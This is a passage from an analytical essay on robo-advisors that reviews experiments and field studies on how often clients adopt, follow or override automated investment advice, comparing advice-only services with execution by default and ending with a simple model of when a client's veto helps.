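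| Arrangement | Trading score | Decisions overridden | Chose it for week three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading alone | 0.02 | – | – |
| Passive, no override | 0.13 | – | 27% |
| Passive, override allowed | 0.17 | 12% | 37% |
| Active, no override | 0.55 | – | 40% |
| Active, override allowed | 0.32 | 22% | 43% |

All four versions improved people's trading, but only 37% of participants kept the algorithm. People also overrode the wrong algorithm more often. They rejected 22% of the active algorithm's decisions, which they should have left alone, but only 12% of the passive algorithm's, which a good trader would often have replaced.

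A right to override may encourage adoption, as Gaudeul and Giannetti conclude, but the effect is less certain than they suggest. Across both algorithms, 40% of those who could override chose to continue, against 33% of those who could not. If the right made no difference, a plain comparison would show a gap this large by chance about one time in seven. The effect looks stronger among people who had used the algorithm in the week just before they chose, at 40% against 29%. This difference is highly significant in the researchers' regression, but a plain comparison would still show one this large by chance about one time in nine. In the same group, the type of algorithm mattered more, with 45% keeping the active one and 25% the passive one.

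Adoption therefore doesn't require the right to override. A third of participants accepted an algorithm they couldn't overrule, and 60% of those who could overrule theirs turned it down. Participants in the binding groups committed themselves for a full week, whereas real clients can leave at any time, even if they hold a discretionary account.

Gaudeul and Giannetti's results suggest that an override reduces the average gain from a good algorithm, though they recommend it as a simple way to overcome reluctance to use one. The binding version of the active algorithm raised the trading score by 0.54, and 40% of people chose it, for an average gain of about 0.21 per person offered it. With an override, the score rose by 0.30 and 43% chose it, for an average gain of 0.13. The few extra users did not make up for the good decisions that people overrode. The override did help with the passive algorithm,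 because it attracted more people and did not make their trading worse. These averages are rough because they assume that those who chose the algorithm would gain as much as the average participant. They also leave out bad advice, when a right to refuse matters most.

### Algorithm aversion and simpler explanations

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a person, even when the algorithm performs better. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Investment algorithms make many mistakes. Even the best strategy in the Pisa market was right only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing. Each week had 63 decisions (three stocks over 21 rounds), so luck alone would typically move a week's success rate by about six percentage points, more than the algorithm's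 advantage. A careful participant would have needed about seven weeks to tell with reasonable confidence that the algorithm did better than doing nothing.

Participants relied on their week's results anyway. Among those whose algorithm had been least successful, 25% kept it, compared with more than 40% of those whose algorithm was in the top half. They judged their own trading in much the same way. A ten-point increase in the algorithm's success rate raised adoption by seven or eight points, and a ten-point increase in participants' success rate when trading alone lowered it by seven to ten. They seem to have mistaken luck for skill in both cases. If they were especially unforgiving of software, its results should have affected adoption more than their own did.

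The experiment also didn't offer a human adviser, so participants who refused the algorithm may not have wanted to delegate to anyone. Of those who refused, 40% said they liked to keep control and 18% said trading was fun, and both reasons would apply equally to a human manager. Another 25% thought the algorithm made their results worse. The experiment probably exaggerates the appeal of trading, since it was a three-week game with an average payment of €17.80, and rearranging a pension is less fun. Other research is also mixed, and Gaudeul and Giannetti cite several studies in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's.

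Cost can't explain the refusals in Pisa, but it may explain some in the real market. A robo-advisor's annual fee of 0.25% is low compared with a human adviser's, but it is an extra charge for an investor who could buy one broad fund and leave it alone, and who therefore has little need of the service.

Inertia probably explains more of the low take-up than distrust does. In French workplace savings plans, only 14,635 of the 646,884 employees offered a robo-advisor subscribed, or about 2.3%. Most people rarely think about their savings plan, so it is unlikely that nearly all the others assessed the software and found it untrustworthy.

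Schulz and colleagues used the records of 11,302 clients of the German bank, which launched its robo-advisor in early 2018, to look for the effects of habit. They expected long-standing clients to be less willing to switch because they were used to dealing with a person, and they expected richer clients and those who had recently invested on their own to be more willing. They found that experience with the bank could both help and hinder take-up. Early take-up may also have been low because many clients had never heard of the robo-advisor. The bank had forbidden its advisers to bring it up unless a client asked.

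Aversion to algorithms as such probably explains only a small part of who uses robo-advisors. If it were the main obstacle, lowering a minimum balance would not have brought in so many new clients, and people in Pisa would have preferred the algorithm that did nothing to the one that traded. Someone can also want a person to talk to without distrusting the software.

The people who could gain the most from robo-advisors are often the ones who don't use them. In Pisa, 41% of the participants least prone to the disposition effect kept the algorithm, compared with 32% of those most prone to it. Adopters at the Indian brokerage were also less prone to common trading mistakes than other clients, although the two groups were similar in age and other demographics. An opt-in service will tend to attract investors who already take an interest in their money and miss many whose portfolios most need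 improvement.

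## How closely clients follow automated advice

A client of an advice-only service can accept each recommendation, ignore it or move part of the way towards it. Researchers can measure the overall effect as pass-through, the share of a difference between two recommendations that appears in clients' final choices.

Suppose a service picks half its clients at random and tells them to hold 60% of their money in risky funds, and tells the other half to hold 20%. The first group ends up with 45% on average and the second with 30%. The recommendations differ by 40 percentage points and the final portfolios by 15, so pass-through, the share of the difference in advice that appears in the portfolios, is 15/40, or 37.5%. Comparing two groups is safer than comparing clients before and after the advice, because people often change their minds when they look at a decision twice.

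### Two AI-generated pension portfolios

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55. All had workplace pensions in which they chose the investments and bore the risk. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. A computer then simulated the portfolio's growth until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won (about $20).

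After this first choice, the researchers showed each participant a second portfolio and said that an AI system had built it. They had made two portfolios by giving the same table to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio had 60% in high-risk products, and GPT-4o's had 20%. Each participant saw one of the two at random, and half also saw a short paragraph explaining its logic. Everyone then entered a final portfolio.

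With eleven products, the researchers needed a single number for how close a portfolio was to each recommendation. If A is the aggressive recommendation, C the conservative one and p the participant's portfolio, each written as a list of eleven percentages, the position of p is:

(A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists' entries for each financial product and adding the results. The position is 0 for the conservative recommendation and 1 for the aggressive one. A participant who shifts ten percentage points from the guaranteed product to GPT-4 Turbo's largest holding raises their position by 0.26. Pass-through is the gap between the two groups' average final positions, adjusted for where participants started. It was 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%.

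The same calculation works for single features of the portfolios:

| Feature | Gap between recommendations | Gap between final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | 0.01 | None detected |

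The Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's expected return above the safe rate divided by its volatility, measures return relative to risk. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on this ratio. However, the two recommended portfolios had similar ratios, and their ranking depended on the assumed correlation between the products' returns. GPT-4o's portfolio had the higher ratio if the returns were uncorrelated, and GPT-4 Turbo's did if the correlation was 0.2. The experiment therefore shows that advice can raise or lower the risk people take, but it could hardly have shown whether they prefer the more efficient of two portfolios.

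After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. Very few copied it exactly. Those who changed their portfolios made about half the suggested change on average, or 41% if people who changed nothing count as zero. They also made many changes that were not recommended. Participants were responding to the particular portfolio they saw, since their changes were unrelated to the recommendation that the other group received.

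Participants had to retype all eleven percentages, so keeping the first portfolio took about as much effort as copying the new one. Laziness therefore can't easily explain why they kept so much of their first choice.

Choi and colleagues ran the experiment in spring 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Newer models may give better advice, and people may also trust it more now that they are used to asking for it. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports a survey in which around half the respondents use language models for personal financial advice. The choice of model could still matter a good deal, since these two models from one company gave very different answers to the same question. Each model's own answers also varied when the researchers asked it the question 100 times. They used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and only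 16 times for GPT-4o.

### Accepting or changing a risk score

The Korean participants risked only a small bonus, but Boulu-Reshef and colleagues studied people investing their own money at the French robo-advisor that places clients in profiles from 2 to 10. Over 105 days, clients signed 4,645 contracts for the firm's main savings plan, either accepting the recommended profile or choosing another from a comparison panel.

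Clients accepted the recommended profile in about 55% of contracts. They chose a riskier profile in 1,645 cases and a safer one in 448. The acceptance rate was about 80% to 90% for profiles 2 to 6, but below 50% for profile 8 and below 40% for profile 9. Nearly three-quarters of those who rejected profile 8, which is 70% stocks, chose profile 10, which is 100% stocks. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many of these clients had decided on an all-stock portfolio before they saw the recommendation.

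These clients weren't necessarily wrong. A young client with most of her savings in a bank deposit could sensibly put all of this account into stocks. The trial can't distinguish her from someone who is overconfident after a few good years in the market, because nobody knows which profile was right for each client. There is some evidence that the recommended profiles were a reasonable starting point. An earlier study of the French robo-advisor Yomoni, summarised in Institut Louis Bachelier's *Review of the workshop financial advice profiling and portfolio choice of households*, found its recommended risk profiles broadly in line with portfolio theory.

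Phone users had about 37% higher odds of accepting the advice than people on a computer, and first-time users had about 39% higher odds than returning ones. Either difference would raise a 50% acceptance rate to about 58%. These are correlations, since clients chose their own device. Phone users also opened the comparison panel less often, so some of their acceptance may come from not looking at the alternatives. First-time users accepted more often even though they opened the panel more often.

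The 55% figure covers only people who signed a contract. It excludes visitors who disliked their recommendation and left the site, so acceptance among everyone who saw a recommendation was probably lower. These clients also had not first built their own portfolio on the site, as the Koreans had, and accepting took less work than typing in eleven numbers. Both differences make it easier to accept the advice unchanged.

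### Explanations, proofs and trust

The French trial mainly tested the effect of an explanation. Half the clients, chosen at random, saw a bar chart of the factors behind their score, such as their investment horizon, need for cash and attitude to risk. The acceptance rate was 55.3% with the chart and 54.6% without it. The number of contracts was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about four percentage points. The chart also had no reliable effect on how far clients moved when they chose a different profile.

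This is good evidence against one kind of explanation. But the chart showed the average for everyone with the same score and none of the client's own answers. If the software had misjudged her, she would have seen the same bars as everyone else in her profile and had no way to find the mistake. Showing her which answers raised her score might help her decide when to refuse the advice, which could be useful even if it lowered acceptance.

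The explanations in Korea were equally generic. Pass-through was 32% without the paragraph of reasons and 41% with it, but that gap could easily be chance. The experiment was much smaller than the French one, and its results are consistent with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 20 percentage points.

A firm could also offer formal verification, a mathematical proof that its software has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. For a robo-advisor, the property might be that no client who reports low risk tolerance ever gets a high-risk portfolio. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people online to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group had a human adviser. The other three had a robo-advisor with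 either no quality assurance, a certificate from an inspection agency, or a mathematical proof that it took account of clients' preferences.

The proof did not increase trust. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 for the robo-advisor with no assurance, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the verified one. Yet the median investment was €65,000 with the verified robo-advisor and €50,000 with each of the others. Tausch and colleagues suggest that the proof may have influenced behaviour without people noticing, but the evidence for this is weak. Average investments were much closer, at about €56,000 with the proof and €52,000 with no assurance, and differences of this size would often arise by chance. Across individuals, people who trusted their adviser more generally invested more.

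Past results affected participants' trust far more than proof did. At the end, the researchers told participants that the adviser had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year, partly because of market conditions. Those told of the gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7, and those told of the loss rated it at 3.4. The students in Pisa also judged an algorithm by a short run of results. A proof is much better evidence about the software than five years of returns, but few clients know what a proof means.

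Making software seem more human has mixed effects. *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2021) used laboratory experiments to compare a chatbot that made small talk and gave investment advice with a plain button that displayed the same advice. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it if it came from the chatbot, but they asked the chatbot less often. In an advice-only service, fewer requests can cancel out the gain from more persuasive advice.

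### Overrides and withdrawals when markets fall

Clients find it easier to agree to a risk profile in a calm market than to keep it after a large loss. Even those with discretionary accounts can respond to a loss by switching to a safer profile or withdrawing their money.

In a theoretical model from *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019), stocks offer a better return for their risk during a recession, which is also when the typical client becomes more cautious. If she sells stocks then and buys them back in better times, she earns less for the risk she takes than if she had kept her share of stocks fixed. The paper also notes that Wealthfront let clients change their risk score only once a month, which slows them down but leaves the decision to them.

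The best data on real clients come from the crash of early 2020. Boulu-Reshef and Jones, in *Good old lockdown*, used the records of a leading French robo-advisor:

| Month in 2020 | Withdrawals | Amount withdrawn | Unscheduled deposits | Amount deposited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 74 | €0.9 million | 2,529 | €9.9 million |
| March | 141 | €2.5 million | 3,785 | €10.2 million |
| April | 66 | €0.7 million | 2,963 | €7.3 million |

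Withdrawals nearly doubled in March but were still rare. At least 9,900 people had joined by then, so no more than about 1.4% of clients took money out that month. The deposits include money from new clients, so they overstate how confident existing clients were. People who had joined before the crash did become more likely to make an extra deposit, but the longest-standing clients became less likely to make their regular monthly one, so some of the extra money may have replaced planned saving.

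American firms described similar behaviour. Betterment told InvestmentNews that its clients' most common reaction in late February 2020 was to buy while prices were low, although some moved to cash or a safer mix of investments (*How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off*). InvestmentNews had earlier reported that Wealthfront saw fewer changes of risk score in January 2016 than a year before, despite falling markets (*For robo-advisers, the next bear market will be a big test*, 2016). Both companies had a reason to publicise calm clients, and neither gave detailed figures. Clients of Schwab's hybrid service made nearly 40% more appointments with financial planners in March 2020 than in February, according to the company (*2020 Robo Investor Snapshot*, 2020).

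Clients also need a working website to override a robo-advisor. Betterment's and Wealthfront's sites both crashed during a sharp market fall in February 2018, InvestmentNews reported, though they stayed up in 2020.

So most clients did not panic, at least in a crash that lasted less than two months and came with large government support for incomes. A decline of several years would be a harder test. Clients who did nothing in March 2020 may have trusted the plan, or they may not have looked at their accounts. Either way, a portfolio drifts from its target when the client ignores an advice-only service, whereas a discretionary service rebalances it for her. *Do robots help us make better choices?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a French savings plan that emails clients when their portfolios move too far from the target but leaves them free to ignore the message.

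Clients who frequently intervene in a robo-advisor's work may do worse than those who leave it alone. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a Chinese company that matches individual lenders with borrowers and offers lenders a robo-advisor to choose loans. Lenders tended to adjust how much they used the robo-advisor based on its recent performance, and these changes often made their results worse.

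### Whether clients can tell good advice from bad

Karnofsky's argument for limiting AI to advice relies partly on a person who can refuse a bad recommendation. Partial following shows that clients don't do whatever the software recommends, but it doesn't show that they tell good advice from bad. A client could move halfway towards every recommendation, whatever its quality, without exercising much judgement. If clients are judging quality, they should follow advice more closely when it is better than their own choice.

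There is little sign of this in the Korean data. About 59% of participants started with a portfolio that had a lower Sharpe ratio than the recommendation. They changed their portfolios more than the others did but ended up no closer to the advice. When the researchers asked afterwards, 27% of all participants believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. People with this mistaken belief closed 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Some of them may have adopted the belief later to justify ignoring the advice.

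The AI knew nothing about these participants, and everyone in a group saw the same portfolio, so a cautious person had good reason to take only part of an aggressive recommendation. Combining two imperfect opinions is also often wiser than relying on one. But people's reliance on advice seems to depend too little on how useful it is. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports that they relied too much on the algorithm when their own knowledge was more valuable, and too little when their knowledge was less valuable.

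*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. Sixty people each played invented investors with preferences such as steady dividends or undervalued companies. They described these preferences to a chatbot, discussed four stocks with it, and ranked the stocks. The researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). The average was 0.11 with a chatbot that ignored the investor's preferences, and 0.48 with one that used them and had understood most of them correctly. When the chatbot had misunderstood at least half, the average was −0.23, so the conversation seems to have steered people towards unsuitable stocks.

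Participants could hardly tell the better adviser from the worse one. They gave almost the same trust ratings to a chatbot that ignored their preferences as to one that used them. In a second comparison, they were more willing to use an outgoing chatbot than a conscientious one, although their rankings were worse with it. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the user provides "no safety net" when the model makes a mistake. The study was small and used Llama 3.1 8B, a model far weaker than today's. A stronger model would misunderstand people less often, but its remaining mistakes would be no easier for a beginner to spot.

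Results in medicine are mixed on whether people follow good advice more closely than poor advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found no significant difference in how far good and poor advice shifted participants' decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. People assessing a medical image can check the AI's number against what they see, but an investor has no similar check, since even a good portfolio may lose money for years.

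Investors therefore seem to depart from advice mostly because they are attached to what they already had in mind. The students in Pisa overrode the better algorithm more often than the worse one, and the French clients who jumped to an all-stock portfolio fit the same pattern, though some of them may have had good reasons. None of these studies tested obviously terrible advice on experienced investors, such as putting a whole pension into one small company. People would probably refuse such advice more often. The mistakes investors accept are likely to be plausible ones, such as a portfolio that is slightly too risky or a fund that is slightly too expensive.

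Attachment to a first choice still offers some protection against bad advice, because the cost of a wrong portfolio grows with the square of the error. Suppose the client from the earlier example, whose best share in stocks is 50%, starts there and receives bad advice to hold 100%. Following it fully would cost her the equivalent of 1.5% a year. If she moves 40% of the way, about the Korean average, she holds 70% and loses only 0.24%. Now suppose she starts at 100% and receives good advice to hold 50%. Moving 40% of the way takes her to 80% and cuts her loss from 1.5% to 0.54%. She gets 64% of the benefit of the good advice and 16% of the harm from the bad advice, even though she can't tell them apart.

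This works only if the client has a sensible choice of her own to start from, and many people come to a robo-advisor because they don't. A client who accepts the recommended profile exactly, as happened in more than half the French contracts, takes on the whole error if the profile is wrong. A provider that knew clients would move about 40% of the way to its recommendation could also compensate, recommending a change of 50 percentage points to shift them by 20.

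## Advice compared with execution by default

An advice-only service and one that executes by default can show a client the same recommendation, and she can refuse it in both cases. The only difference is that if she does nothing, the second service carries out the recommendation and the first does not.

Far more American employees join a workplace pension plan when their employer enrols them unless they opt out than when they have to sign up. Many then stay with the contribution rate and fund their employer chose. Some put off the decision, some never notice there is one, and some assume the default is what an expert would pick.

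Two studies measure how much the default matters when software recommends the portfolio. It mattered a lot in an experiment, but seemed to matter very little in a study of real savings plans.

### The ten-week experiment

Lambrecht and colleagues assigned 1,000 people to invest alone, with advice only or with execution by default. Of these, 742 invested between May and July 2022. Each had £50 and could make one decision a week. At the end, the researchers drew 100 participants at random and paid them what their portfolios were worth. About 80% of each group signed up, so the offer of an algorithm made people neither more nor less likely to take part.

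The researchers first measured each person's attitude to risk by having them choose one of five lotteries. The safest paid 760 points for certain, and the riskiest paid either 40 or 1,660. The choice gave each person a risk aversion score between 0 and 3, which the algorithm used to calculate the best portfolio.

Every week, one of three equally likely outcomes determined what each asset was worth. The table shows what £100 became:

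| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (like cash) | £90 | £90 | £90 | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | £280 | £10 | £10 | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | £10 | £280 | £10 | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | £120 | £120 | £36 | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset A lost 10% a week, which was meant partly to imitate inflation and partly to discourage people from doing nothing. B and C broke even on average but were extremely risky. Anyone who wanted some of that risk did better to split their money equally between B and C. The average return was the same as for either alone, but £100 split this way became £145 in two outcomes out of three.

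£100 split into £40 of A, £30 of B and £30 of C became £123, £123 or £42, depending on the outcome, which was more than D paid in every case. D still looked attractive because it did better than any other single asset in two of the three outcomes.

In the first two groups, all the money started in A, and each week's portfolio carried over unless the participant changed it. In the third group, the software applied the recommended portfolio every week unless the participant entered a different one. Everyone got a weekly reminder to check their portfolio.

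| Result | No robo-advisor | Advice only | Execution by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with rebalancing that improved the portfolio | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| B and C held in balance | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in asset D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Wholly in asset A in week 10 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Visited the site in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Average loss against the best portfolio | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

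The last row uses the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum an investor would value as highly as a given risky portfolio. Lambrecht and colleagues calculated each person's loss by subtracting the certainty equivalent of their actual choices from that of the best possible ones. Execution by default reduced this loss by £7.45 compared with no robo-advisor, a large gain on £50. Advice alone accounts for £4.63 of the reduction, and the default for the other £2.82.

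The £7.45 measures how much better the choices were, judged by each person's attitude to risk, before anyone knew how the assets would do. Participants did not end up £7.45 richer. The average portfolio was worth only £19.22 after ten weeks, because most people held a lot of an asset that lost 10% a week.

The default more than doubled the share of weeks in which people rebalanced well, but it was no better than advice at keeping them out of D. People could only end up in D by choosing to buy it, so a recommendation was enough to put many of them off. They could fail to rebalance without making any decision, and advice helps much less in that case.

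The number of people wholly in cash fell from 60 out of 238 to one out of 242, but this is weak evidence that the default made anyone more willing to invest. People in the first two groups who never touched their accounts stayed wholly in cash for all ten weeks, while those in the third group who did nothing held the algorithm's recommended portfolio, which always included at least a little of the risky assets.

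For cautious people, holding only cash was also a small mistake. The algorithm recommended that the most cautious group keep 98% in A for the first three weeks and 93% after that. Based on the returns in the table, keeping everything in A for ten weeks would have cost such a person about 55p compared with the best portfolio, while it would have cost someone indifferent to risk £32.57. The average losses therefore depend heavily on how many bold investors were in the sample.

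### When people overrode the algorithm

In about 10% of weeks, participants in the default group overrode the algorithm and moved to a portfolio that was worse for them. In a 2023 version of their paper, Lambrecht and colleagues use a broader measure, counting a recommendation as followed if the amount in every asset was within 10% of the recommended amount. By this measure, people followed the recommendation in 82% of weeks under execution by default and 25% with advice only.

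Part of this gap comes from people who never looked. Among those who visited the site in a given week, 71% ended up with the recommended portfolio under execution by default and 44% with advice only, which is still a gap of 27 percentage points. Leaving a portfolio in place is easier than entering one, and people may trust a choice more when the software has already made it. The comparison is imperfect because different kinds of people may have logged in under each arrangement.

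People in the default group deviated further from the recommendation after a week in which every risky asset lost money. Weekly outcomes were independent, so a bad week was no reason to deviate. They also deviated more once Asset D was available. One participant emailed the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that he or she would overrule the algorithm from then on.

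Some people may override software because they like making decisions themselves. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) found that people delegated too little to both an AI agent and a human one, even after learning that both outperformed them. They were more willing to delegate to the AI, so distrust of software can't have been the main reason.

Over these ten weeks, the default group visited the site more often than the advice-only group, although Gwern Branwen's argument about tools and agents suggests that people would stop checking software that acts for them. On about two-thirds of their visits, they left the algorithm's portfolio unchanged, so they were mostly monitoring it. But ten weeks is a short test, participants received regular reminders, and 44% of the default group did not visit in the final week.

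### Rebalancing alerts in French savings plans

In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied people investing their own money through French workplace savings plans. The asset manager Amundi introduced a robo-advisor to these plans in August 2017. Employees who subscribe answer a questionnaire and receive a recommended mix of the funds their employer offers. If they accept the recommendation, the software implements it, and after that the service only gives advice.

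The software compares each subscriber's portfolio with the target and sends an email when the gap passes a set threshold. This happens in 8.6% of months, or about once a year. A subscriber who logs in sees the trades that would restore the target and can accept them.

Subscribers chose to join, so Bianchi and Brière needed a comparison group with a similar interest in the service. They used employees who had started to sign up but never subscribed, whom they call "robo-curious". There were 14,635 subscribers and 175,342 robo-curious employees. The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the robo-curious and followed both groups from January 2016 to June 2021. Because they knew the software's rules, they could work out when each robo-curious employee would have received an alert.

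The alerts clearly made subscribers more likely to rebalance. Curious employees were also somewhat more likely to rebalance in months when they would have received an alert, presumably because they had noticed the same market movements, but the increase was about 29 percentage points larger for subscribers. A month after the alert, subscribers were about as close to their target share of stocks as they had been the month before it, while curious employees had drifted about four percentage points further from theirs.

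Subscribers also logged in about 0.28 more times per month, compared with an average of one. They put three percentage points more of their money in stocks, and their returns rose by 2.6 percentage points a year relative to the curious. On the average balance of €34,811, that would be about €905 a year.

This last figure probably overstates the software's effect. Three extra percentage points in stocks would add only 0.3 points to the annual return even if stocks beat the other funds by ten points a year. Bianchi and Brière attribute nearly half of the increase to rebalancing. They compared subscribers with 1,295 curious employees whose portfolios were already close to the recommendation, so subscribing would have changed little at the start. Subscribers' returns still rose by 1.2 points a year relative to this group's. That is a large gain from about one alert a year, at a time when the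 average portfolio was six percentage points from its target. Some subscribers may have joined just as they began to take more interest in their savings, and the years studied included a crash with an unusually fast recovery.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Returns increased by 2.9 points relative to employees who had ignored the offer and by 4.2 points relative to those whose employers had never made it. It is fairly certain that returns rose, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

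### The cost of leaving rebalancing to clients

Bianchi and Brière then estimated what subscribers would have earned if the software had rebalanced their portfolios immediately after each alert. They found a tiny difference, which they put at 0.025% a year in their introduction and 0.054% in their detailed analysis. The larger figure fits the total returns they report over nearly four years, 12.61% for subscribers and 12.85% with automatic rebalancing, and the 0.05% a year they gave in a conference presentation. On €34,811, client control cost about €9 a year by the lower estimate and €19 by the higher. The service costs the average client about €15 a year.

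This cost is low even though subscribers rebalanced after only about 44% of alerts. When they did rebalance, they followed the recommendation about 85% of the time. When markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020, they rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. Rebalancing in a falling market usually means buying more of what has just lost money, which people are reluctant to do. Participants in the British experiment also departed further from the algorithm after losses.

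The effect varied widely around the average. With automatic rebalancing, one subscriber in twenty would have earned at least 2.9 percentage points more a year, or about €1,010 on the average balance, while another one in twenty would have earned at least 1.3 points less. Much of this variation is luck. Someone who ignored an alert to buy stocks in March 2020 lost out because prices soon recovered, but the same choice could have looked wise if the decline had lasted several years.

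Brière works at Amundi, which runs the service and supplied the data. Bianchi and Brière declare no material interest in the research, and an outside body confirmed that their results can be reproduced from the data. Her position gives no reason to doubt the calculations, but a company that sells an advice-only service benefits from evidence that client control costs almost nothing.

In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi argues that the small cost is justified because people who make their own decisions may learn to manage money. He compares the alerts to a fitness tracker, which helps mainly by making people notice their habits. He also says that five years of data can't show whether clients gain lasting skills. More frequent logins are weak evidence of learning. Leaving the decision to clients also isn't the only way to increase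 logins, since people in the British experiment logged in most often when the software acted for them.

Client control may also affect who benefits. In *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) compared groups of employees in the same plans. Women were less likely than men to subscribe, particularly when the software recommended more stocks. Men and women had earned similar returns before the service was introduced, but afterwards men's returns were 0.48 percentage points a year higher, although the software did not use gender. Part of this gap arose because women reported a lower tolerance for risk, so the software recommended fewer stocks to them. But the service narrowed the gap in returns between richer and poorer investors by 37%, and between older and younger investors by 74%.

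### Why the two results differ

The studies disagree mostly because they cover different decisions. The French estimate covers only rebalancing by people who had already subscribed and accepted a portfolio, while the experiment covers every weekly allocation, including the first move out of cash. A British participant who ignored all the advice stayed in cash and lowered the average for the advice-only group. A French employee who ignored the offer never became a subscriber, so the €9 to €19 estimate leaves out whatever that employee lost. Nearly all the employees with access to the service never subscribed.

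If subscribing improved returns by even a tenth of the estimated 2.6 points, each non-subscriber who would have gained as much lost about €90 a year, several times the cost of missed rebalancing. Failing to sign up is therefore probably the more expensive form of inertia in these plans.

Inaction was also much more harmful in the experimental market. For a fairly bold participant with a risk aversion of 0.2, the best portfolio from week four was 19% in A and 40.5% each in B and C. If she starts a week with £50 in that portfolio and the first outcome occurs, her £20.25 in B becomes £56.70 and her £20.25 in C becomes £2.03. If she then leaves the portfolio alone, 84% of her money stays in B, which has a two-in-three chance of losing nine-tenths of its value the following week.

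Portfolios of ordinary funds don't drift like this. When the French software sent an alert, the average portfolio was 6.2 percentage points from its target share of stocks. The client in the earlier example has a risk aversion of 3 and a stock fund whose returns have a standard deviation of 20%. Being 6.2 points off target for a whole year would cost her the equivalent of 0.02%, or about €8 on the average French balance. This method differs from Bianchi and Brière's, but it also suggests that a missed rebalancing usually costs little.

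The studies also measure different things. Lambrecht and colleagues use certainty equivalents, which fall when people take more risk than they want, while Bianchi and Brière compare realised returns without adjusting for that risk. A client who skips rebalancing while stocks rise ends up with more stocks and often a higher return, so the extra risk can look like a benefit. The French figure may therefore understate the cost of client control, though the calculation above suggests the true cost is still small for most people.

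Neither study tests a faulty or self-interested algorithm. The British algorithm was designed to be right, and the French alerts only prompt people to return to a portfolio they have already accepted, so almost any override was likely to be a mistake or a matter of luck. An invented example in which the software is sometimes wrong can help show when an override protects the client.

### When a veto protects the client

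This model is an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose a recommendation is good with probability *q*. If it takes effect, a good recommendation gains the client an amount *G*, and a bad one loses her *L*. If it doesn't take effect, she neither gains nor loses. Let *g* be the share of good recommendations that take effect and *b* the share of bad ones. The average value of a recommendation is then:

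*qgG* − (1 − *q*)*bL*

With an advice-only service, *g* and *b* are the shares that clients follow. With execution by default, they are the shares that clients don't stop. If clients can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, *g* and *b* are equal, and the formula becomes:

*g* × [*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*]

The part in square brackets is what the client would get if the software carried out everything without her being able to veto it. A veto used without judgement only multiplies this amount by a number between 0 and 1, so it reduces the harm from poor software and the benefit from good software in the same proportion and cannot turn a loss into a gain.

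Suppose a good recommendation gains £10 and a bad one loses £30. Without a veto, software that is right 90% of the time gains £6 per recommendation on average, and software that is right 70% of the time loses £2. The model uses the experiment's rates for how often recommendations take effect, which are 82% under execution by default and 25% with advice only. The default therefore determines whether a recommendation takes effect in 57% of cases, the difference between the two rates.

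The last two rows of the table assume that, in the remaining 43% of cases, clients accept every good recommendation and refuse every bad one.

| Arrangement | Clients' judgement | Software right 90% of the time | Software right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Not used | £6.00 | −£2.00 |
| Execution by default | None | £4.92 | −£1.64 |
| Advice only | None | £1.50 | −£0.50 |
| Execution by default | Perfect when used | £7.29 | £1.87 |
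| Advice only | Perfect when used | £3.87 | £3.01 |

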